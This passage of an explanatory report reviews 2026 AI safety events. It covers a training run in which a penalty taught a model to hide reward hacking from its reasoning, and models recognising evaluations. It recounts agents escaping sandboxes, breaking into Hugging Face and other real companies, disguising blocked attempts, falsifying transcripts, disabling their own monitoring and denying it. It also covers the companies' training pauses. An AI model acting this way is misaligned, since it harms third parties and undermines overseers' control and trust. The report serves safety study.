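Adding a safeguard during training can damage another one. Developers try to discourage reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In one small training run at Google, the penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61% during training, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

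Over the course of training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end of training as at the start.

Google also looked at a similar run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any released model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But the direction is expected, because a model can avoid this kind of penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them.

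Developers therefore need to decide before a training run which parts of the model's output can affect its score. They can't easily correct a mistake halfway through, since a harsher penalty might only teach the model to conceal more, and they have already weakened the monitor they would use to find the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

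Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet the model's control over that reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, for reasons OpenAI is still investigating.

### Tests that the model recognises

In one of Apollo Research's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

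A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In AISI's hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, so its attacks may overstate what it would do in reality. However, AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before breaking the rules. A model's belief that it is in a test is therefore not much reassurance.

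OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by simulating real work, but Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of jobs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every job in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes the improvement more believable, but OpenAI could detect awareness only when a model wrote it down, and Astra tends to write shorter, less informative reasoning than Sol.

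Developers also can't measure a problem until somebody invents a test for it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, turned out to have very strong control over its written reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the relevant test did not yet exist.

Companies also choose which results to publish and what counts as passing. OpenAI keeps its full report on Astra's safeguards internal, partly because some details could help attackers. Astra scored below the Critical level on all four of OpenAI's current biology tests, three of which are new. OpenAI set the levels for those three provisionally, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and could reasonably have set them lower.

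To its credit, OpenAI published AISI's and Apollo's unwelcome findings alongside its own. But on 9 September, six days after the release, it revised the system card to put more emphasis on the limits of its alignment tests, including that seeing no failures does not prove a model is reliable. AISI had also been unable to complete its tests of how well monitors could oversee Astra when it worked as an agent, and OpenAI released the model without those results.

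## Incidents during internal testing and after release

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself do harm. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, a developer or an outside tester was running a model with some safeguards deliberately switched off when the model attacked someone's real systems. In other incidents, employees were using an unreleased model for ordinary work.

### A persistent model in limited internal use

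An OpenAI model that disproved a famous conjecture in geometry could work on a problem alone for a very long time. When it hit the limits of its sandbox, it often kept looking for a way past them, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

In one internal evaluation, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The contest's rules were to post entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but rivals had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. If the post had contained confidential data, closing it would have been too late to keep that data private.

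In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private answers to a problem. When an automated scanner blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt and told the user so. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so checks on single actions could miss what the model was doing overall.

Because OpenAI had limited and monitored this use, it could pause access. It later replayed a small set of the jobs that had gone wrong, with new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One of the misses was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. The rating fairly describes the damage, but a similar command might succeed in the future.

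### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. They did share an internal service for installing software, though, and in May they began using it to leave each other notes. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives these dates:

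| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team notices forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get online again |
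| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert shows agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, tells Hugging Face and starts containment |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

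OpenAI had three chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in and is also described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff understood that agents were leaving messages and moving through the network, but didn't see this as a reason to stop. In July, staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how closely the agents were working together. Within about a day of the restart, the agents used a different flaw to get back online.

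The attack itself was much faster. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face initially knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not which model. Hugging Face had therefore announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. It is unclear what ended the attack. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI credited Hugging Face's security team and agents with detecting and stopping it. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack wound down after many of the attacking agents' runs ended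 on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended together.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Its main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they assumed that a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. A safety team that considered only what the agents stood to gain would not have predicted the attack.

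Part of the cause was a badly prepared test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing such tasks beforehand would have been a simple safeguard. Training also contributed to the problem. OpenAI found that it had rewarded its models for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and that both habits became more common as training went on.

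OpenAI had switched off its filters for the test and did not monitor it closely, because its checks on models' reasoning focused on employees' coding work instead of research. The company explained that it had closely monitored only the "highest risk workloads", according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). A test that sets thousands of agents to work on hacking seems to belong in that category. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that closely monitoring agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

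OpenAI says its expanded monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but staff did receive an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Because that alert was real, the more important change is the newer rule that staff must pause a test unless they can show that an alarm is false.

OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around its public products can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven attackers instead of 700, although seven agents might never have organised themselves in the same way.

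METR independently checked only part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI set the dates METR would examine, and the scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI is therefore the only source for why staff let the test continue. The two reports also emphasize different aspects of the tampering. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

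### Anthropic, Meta and a government tester

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the exercises ran in environments from Irregular, the lab that later tested Astra. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

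In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company but stopped after concluding that the target was real. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Even at this low rate, a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect such events.

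Early disclosure of incidents is useful, but the first explanation may be wrong. Anthropic's was too generous to its models. In July, the company thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had seemed to believe that the targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most re-runs.

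The first search had also missed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

None of Anthropic's audits before release had revealed misalignment this serious. Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. As at OpenAI, a broken task had led a persistent model to look elsewhere for a solution.

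In early August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system. An independent testing company had mistakenly given the model internet access through a configuration error, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Safety policies encourage outside testing, but it adds another organisation whose mistakes can let a model reach outside systems. California's law doesn't count sharing a model with outside testers as release, so a developer that prepares its safeguards for the release date could give testers the model before those safeguards are ready.

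The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government safety body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models. In 10 of those runs, the agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet, according to Bhushan's *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (2026). Mythos 5 created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so the isolation hadn't failed. Bhushan points out that the agents could do more than they were authorized to do. AISI paused its highest-risk tests, added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet use, and resumed most of its evaluation work about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

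### Incidents that took months to surface

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay that long can come from slow detection or slow disclosure, and a stricter reporting deadline would help only with disclosure.

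Detection was slow in a smaller case at Anthropic. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented an eyewitness account of an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic already sells this model, but the incident happened in an internal test in which the model made up tasks for itself on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out purchases, logins and anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

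The Philadelphia police system marked the fake murder tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026). The police criticised the company for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

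The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic published on 9 October. In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or accessed data that was supposed to require a fee. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that some cases involved American government websites and rates the real-world impact as minimal.

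By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI may have searched the earlier months more thoroughly, or may still be investigating the later ones, so the dates don't establish that the agents behaved better from July onwards.

Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. There had been a hint of this before release, when Astra altered a safeguard that was blocking it in a simulated coding job. Whatever the reason, an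 agent should not have permission to change the system that monitors it, and a developer can remove that permission before employees start using the model.

### The incidents side by side

Dashes mark gaps in this comparison.

| Incident | Stage | Safeguard missing or weakened | Who noticed | Time until it stopped | When those affected were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited internal use | Monitoring of whole sequences of actions | OpenAI | — | — |
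| Hugging Face, July | Internal testing | Filters off; research work only partly monitored | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | About two days | Hugging Face found the attack itself; OpenAI admitted its part nine days after the start |
| Three Claude incidents, from April | Testing in a partner's environment before release | Isolation and live monitoring | Anthropic, in July | 10 to 34 hours per run | 27 July, about three to four months after the earliest |
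| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | As above | As above | Anthropic, in August | As above | At least six months later |
| Meta's model | Testing during development | Isolation | — | — | — |
| AISI's hacking challenge | Government testing | Limits on internet use; live monitoring | — | — | — |
| Medicare, June | — | — | — | — | September |
| False police tip, 18 July | Internal test of a released model | A rule against submitting forms; monitoring | Anthropic, on 28 September | A single action | By 9 October |
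| OpenAI agent online, 20 September | Research | The automatic stop, which failed | OpenAI's monitors, in about 12 minutes | About 2 hours 40 minutes | — |
| Two OpenAI cases disclosed on 20 October | — | Monitoring, which the agents weakened | — | — | — |

At least six of these ten entries involve a model that was not yet public or was still in pre-release testing, so safeguards that were ready only on release day would have come too late. A deadline of "before internal use" may also be too late if a company takes that to mean before employees start using the model for their work, because tests of dangerous abilities can come earlier. Developers are most likely to switch off refusals and filters during those tests, so isolation and live monitoring need to be ready before the first one and before any outside tester receives the model.

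Where the dates are known, most of the delay in telling victims came before the developer noticed the incident. Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations within four days of starting its search, but the earliest incident was already months old. Legal reporting deadlines generally start when the developer discovers or recognises the incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs could meet every deadline and still tell a victim half a year late. Requiring developers to monitor tests as they run would probably shorten the delay more than cutting a reporting deadline from 15 days to three.

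Live monitoring would have had time to work during the Claude break-ins, since each run lasted at least ten hours. It would have had far less chance to work with the police tip, where the harm was done by sending one form.

### Whether detection lags behind containment

After the summer's incidents, the companies moved quickly to lock down their test environments. On 3 December, Verma (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that nobody can contain or control what they can't see, and that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do.

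The police tip supports this criticism, as do the October cases, where the agents interfered with the monitoring itself. The September case is evidence against it, because OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm within minutes and the failure was in the stop mechanism. The monitors may have done better in September because a research model reaching the internet is a clear breach, whereas deciding whether a model should have filled in a particular form requires judgement.

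Anthropic found a similar contrast when it tested its new monitors on the summer's incidents. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but those that review models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the internet was simulated.

In August and September, OpenAI and Anthropic described what they had changed and said there was more to do. OpenAI now runs high-risk research work inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network control. It has extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training and tests, and is using its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems. It is also clarifying who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart, and such clarity might have helped on 27 June.

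Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier work on monitoring had left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For most of them, the company had only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A new classifier now blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic has also asked outside testers who use pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to check the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that the tasks can be solved. Testers should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access, since that claim may be false. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

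These measures should make a repeat less likely, but they mostly apply to the environments models run in rather than to the models themselves. Independent researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Anthropic's own figures are a reason to agree. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. The company is unsure how well a simulation predicts real behaviour.

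To study where such behaviour comes from, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training exercises that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, which the company's public models did not do to the same degree. To help prevent incidents during testing, developers therefore have to check the exercises before training begins.

### What the disclosed cases leave out

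The public record contains only incidents that somebody found and chose to publish. Anthropic searched its logs because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face had announced an attack. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. A developer that never searched would appear to have a perfect record, so the number of published cases is weak evidence of which company is safest.

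The record probably also makes the share of harm that occurs before release look larger than it is. Companies have complete logs of their own tests, but much of the evidence about a released model may be in customers' systems.

Nobody has counted the incidents that safeguards prevented. Suppose ten attempts got through in a year. The safeguards would have worked 99.9% of the time if they had stopped 10,000 others, but only half the time if they had stopped ten. An incident can reveal that a particular protection was missing, but measuring how well the protections work overall also requires the number of blocked attempts.

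None of these incidents tested the worst case either. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking into systems and breaking out of them, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical. People could still stop the agents in every case here, so the response times are weak evidence of how quickly people could stop a system that had copied itself beyond its developer's reach.

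Better investigations would fill some of these gaps. METR wants independent researchers to establish whether a misbehaving model deceived people, whether it would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, but a narrower one could publish the basic facts sooner. Investigators also depend on companies for access. METR took no payment from OpenAI and stands by its findings, but it acknowledges that while drafting and editing its report, it kept in mind that a harsh one might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders.

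## Cases in which training or release was delayed

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted the training of a model, or kept one from the public, because they thought the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety, according to Forlini. The interruptions ranged from three days of discarded training to a cancelled product:

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | What the company was waiting for |
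|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | RL training of Mythos Preview, which went back to an earlier version | Three days of training lost | Exercises that didn't teach cheating |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its RL exercises | About a month | A rebuilt system for checking them |
| OpenAI, from July | RL training on models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Safer research systems and wider monitoring |
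| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | More than two weeks | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, from July | Cybersecurity tests and higher-risk RL exercises on unreleased models | Several weeks for the exercises | Live monitoring and stronger isolation |
| OpenAI, August | Release of Astra | Several weeks | Protection against misuse and unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | — |
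| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | No fixed end | Better filters against misuse |
| Anthropic, November | Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days per model | Nothing, since the wait ends by itself |

### OpenAI's summer pauses

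Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could restart. On 7 August it announced an extra pause on Astra work, which was still delaying many jobs on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

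Much of OpenAI's work continued, including smaller training runs, other research and product development. The company moved safety and alignment jobs to the hardened systems first, so the people studying the problem probably lost less time than their colleagues.

OpenAI spent most of the time on engineering. It removed shared services that an agent might exploit, reduced standing permissions, and designed its network so that breaking into one job would not by itself give an agent internet access. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had first got online through a shared service, so at least part of this work addressed the cause. OpenAI still told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also cited Astra's hacking ability. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, criticized the timing, writing "Next time let's do it proactively" (quoted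 in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

OpenAI published much less about why it was safe to restart. While the largest run was on hold, the company planned to use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that the large run had restarted once the new requirements were in place, but it gave no results from the smaller runs. The test scores in the announcement were for Astra, not the future version being trained in the large run. The automatic stop failed about three weeks after the restart, so at least one safeguard wasn't reliable when work resumed, though the wider monitoring worked.

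Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI first warned that it might be Critical. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations in the Daybreak programme would get it first, followed by paying customers "in the coming days". OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT or Codex user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but tasks run by software connected directly to the model stop.

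### What the safeguards cost OpenAI

OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but it hasn't given a total for either. Experts told Forlini that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the hack, a separate expense, probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

OpenAI's monitoring continually adds about 20% to the computing power needed for inference, which means running a model to produce output. Ten weeks of monitoring therefore uses as much computing power as two weeks of the work it covers. Over a year, this could easily exceed what was lost in the two-week pause. On a fixed number of computers, the amount of monitored work falls by about a sixth, because work that took 100 units of computing power now takes 120.

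The effect on a whole training run is smaller, because part of the run is spent updating the model rather than running it. If inference used 60% of the computing power (an invented figure), monitoring would add 12% to the total. OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between jobs. A company that budgets only for the pause will still underestimate the cost of the safeguards.

### A cancelled release

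On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had expected to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

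*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the limits of its authority and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately. These faults are more serious in a model that works alone for longer, because its user has fewer chances to notice them.

Of all the delays, this is the clearest case of a test result stopping a release. OpenAI had planned a launch, and the delay wasn't caused by a break-in. The model also failed on its behavior, which a capability threshold doesn't measure. It is hard to say how far the model fell below OpenAI's "bar", which isn't public.

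OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, so customers waited perhaps only a month longer than planned for an upgrade. The cancellation applied only to GPT-6.1's release, so it wouldn't by itself have stopped OpenAI's staff from using the model.

### Anthropic's earlier interruptions

The day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. But Anthropic had stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and at the end of August it disclosed that it had also paused higher-risk RL exercises on unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic may have meant only that it didn't need a pause as broad as OpenAI's. Still, its rivals and the public learned of the RL pause only after most of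 the work had resumed.

Anthropic told Axios that it paused some training to introduce live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It restarted outside testing with stricter practices for the testers. Some reinforcement learning exercises stayed on hold until a person could review them, and others until engineers had updated the monitoring. Restarting each part separately is sensible because each restart then depends on a particular safeguard rather than a general feeling that things have improved.

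Two interruptions came before the summer's break-ins. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code during RL training, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Because staff caught the problem early, the company had to discard only three days of training. It went back to a version from before the model picked up these habits and changed the exercises. If staff had caught the problem several weeks into a run, they would have had much more training to discard and more reason to persuade themselves that the notes were harmless.

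In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its RL exercises for about a month but did not halt training. It had been producing exercises faster than it could vet them, and some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, as Google's small run did. The company flagged more than 10% of the exercises for faults and put those back only after someone had fixed them.

That spring, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The criteria were a good idea because a team given only a return date could have gone back before finishing the work.

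These measures didn't prevent the summer's incidents. Anthropic suspects that the exercise checks prevented worse ones, but admits that faulty exercises still got through. In some cases, automated monitors correctly flagged an exercise, but a human reviewer dismissed the warning as a false alarm. A month-long freeze can't fix that unless the company also changes how its reviewers assess warnings.

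The Next Web reports that Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public but later released it anyway. The government then forced the company to withdraw it in June.

### Anthropic's November delays

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model from November to January. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

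Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against parameter theft. Amodei says that no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay. The delay will continue if progress by January isn't good enough, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This condition is better than a fixed end date, though Anthropic will be judging its own progress.

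Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months and nobody else slowed down, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. Anthropic's shares, which had been on the market for 11 days, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to other news, but the rise counts somewhat against the idea that shareholders will punish any company that slows down. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", but Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own.

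Some readers doubted that it was a real delay. A commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym's post about the announcement, asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on their later training anyway. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is a real sacrifice. Outsiders would need to see the original schedule to know whether training was delayed.

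### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Lifland estimated for the AI Futures Project that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate is counterintuitive because it implies that each day without pretraining postpones them by only about 70 to 100 minutes.

Anthropic is delaying a training run from November to January "while not stopping R&D". Its researchers will keep improving their methods in December, with help from existing models. Pretraining can use those better methods when it starts in January, so the model will arrive later but be better than if it had started in November. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this accumulated progress an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason to delay the use of new models instead of their training.

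The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the extra six weeks. A much simpler calculation than the AI Futures Project's shows how small this loss can be. Suppose research would go 5% faster with the new model than with the current one. After six weeks without it, the company would be about two days behind. If the new model made research 50% faster, the company would be two weeks behind. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much better the new model is than the current one.

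How much the delay matters also depends on where dangerous abilities come from. Lifland and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research considerably and will probably automate it in 2027. On their view, existing models can keep progress going without a new pretraining run. If large pretraining runs matter more than they suppose, the delay matters more too. At the extreme, the delayed model might have been the first dangerous one, and the danger would then arrive up to six weeks later. The median delay may not reflect such cases. If the delay were two days in 90% of possible futures and 42 days in the other 10% (these numbers are also invented), the median would be two days but the average would be six.

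Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate could also be too high, because if a rival would have built the dangerous system first, Anthropic's delay would not postpone that system for the rest of the world.

None of this refutes Anthropic's stated reason for waiting, which was to improve its own security and alignment first. The estimate is a bigger problem for the broader goal Amodei described in September, when he called for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". A delay of three days gives legislators, hospitals and rival companies almost no extra time to prepare.

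### The 14-day wait

In the same group's modelling, the two-week wait slows AI progress more than the six-week delay because it would apply to each new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of that period and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind.

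Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes them more harshly. In an earlier post, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised the slower speed to 85 km/h after reading about the 14 days.

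The rule's wording also leaves two gaps. It covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, so staff could use the new model for other work from the first day. The 14 days start after training, so the company could perhaps use a nearly finished version for research while training continued. A proposal by annawang would close both gaps by requiring the developer to file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor. For a set number of days, the developer could then use that version internally only for safety testing. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example if the developer needed a corrected model to counter a harmful one.

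A delay like this also allows more time for testing, a benefit the forecasts don't include. Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra before its release. Fourteen days would be a clear improvement, though still short for finding faults that appear only in long tasks or among many agents. Lifland also sees some value in practising such delays, since a company that has never held back a new model for two weeks may find it hard to do so for three months.

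### Whether the delays made anything safer

Delays of several weeks are feasible, and the companies used them to build safeguards they had lacked. It is much harder to show that the delays themselves reduced harm, because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept training through August. OpenAI might have built the same protections without stopping, and GPT-6.1 might have caused no harm if customers had received it. The companies also learned a great deal from the incidents that prompted some of the pauses, so even if break-ins became less frequent, we could not tell how much the delays contributed.

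Anthropic's experiment with faulty exercises comes closest to a comparison, because the company also tested the version of the model from before that training, which behaved much better. This is fairly good evidence that removing faulty exercises, as Anthropic did in April, makes a model safer. It doesn't show that the company had to freeze all changes for a month to do so.

Companies could make the next delay more informative by recording the original schedule, the safeguard they are waiting for and the test that will allow a restart, and letting an outside assessor check them afterwards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought companies should use the extra time for serious preventative controls, which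 still seemed to him to be missing in early September.

### A lawsuit over slowing down

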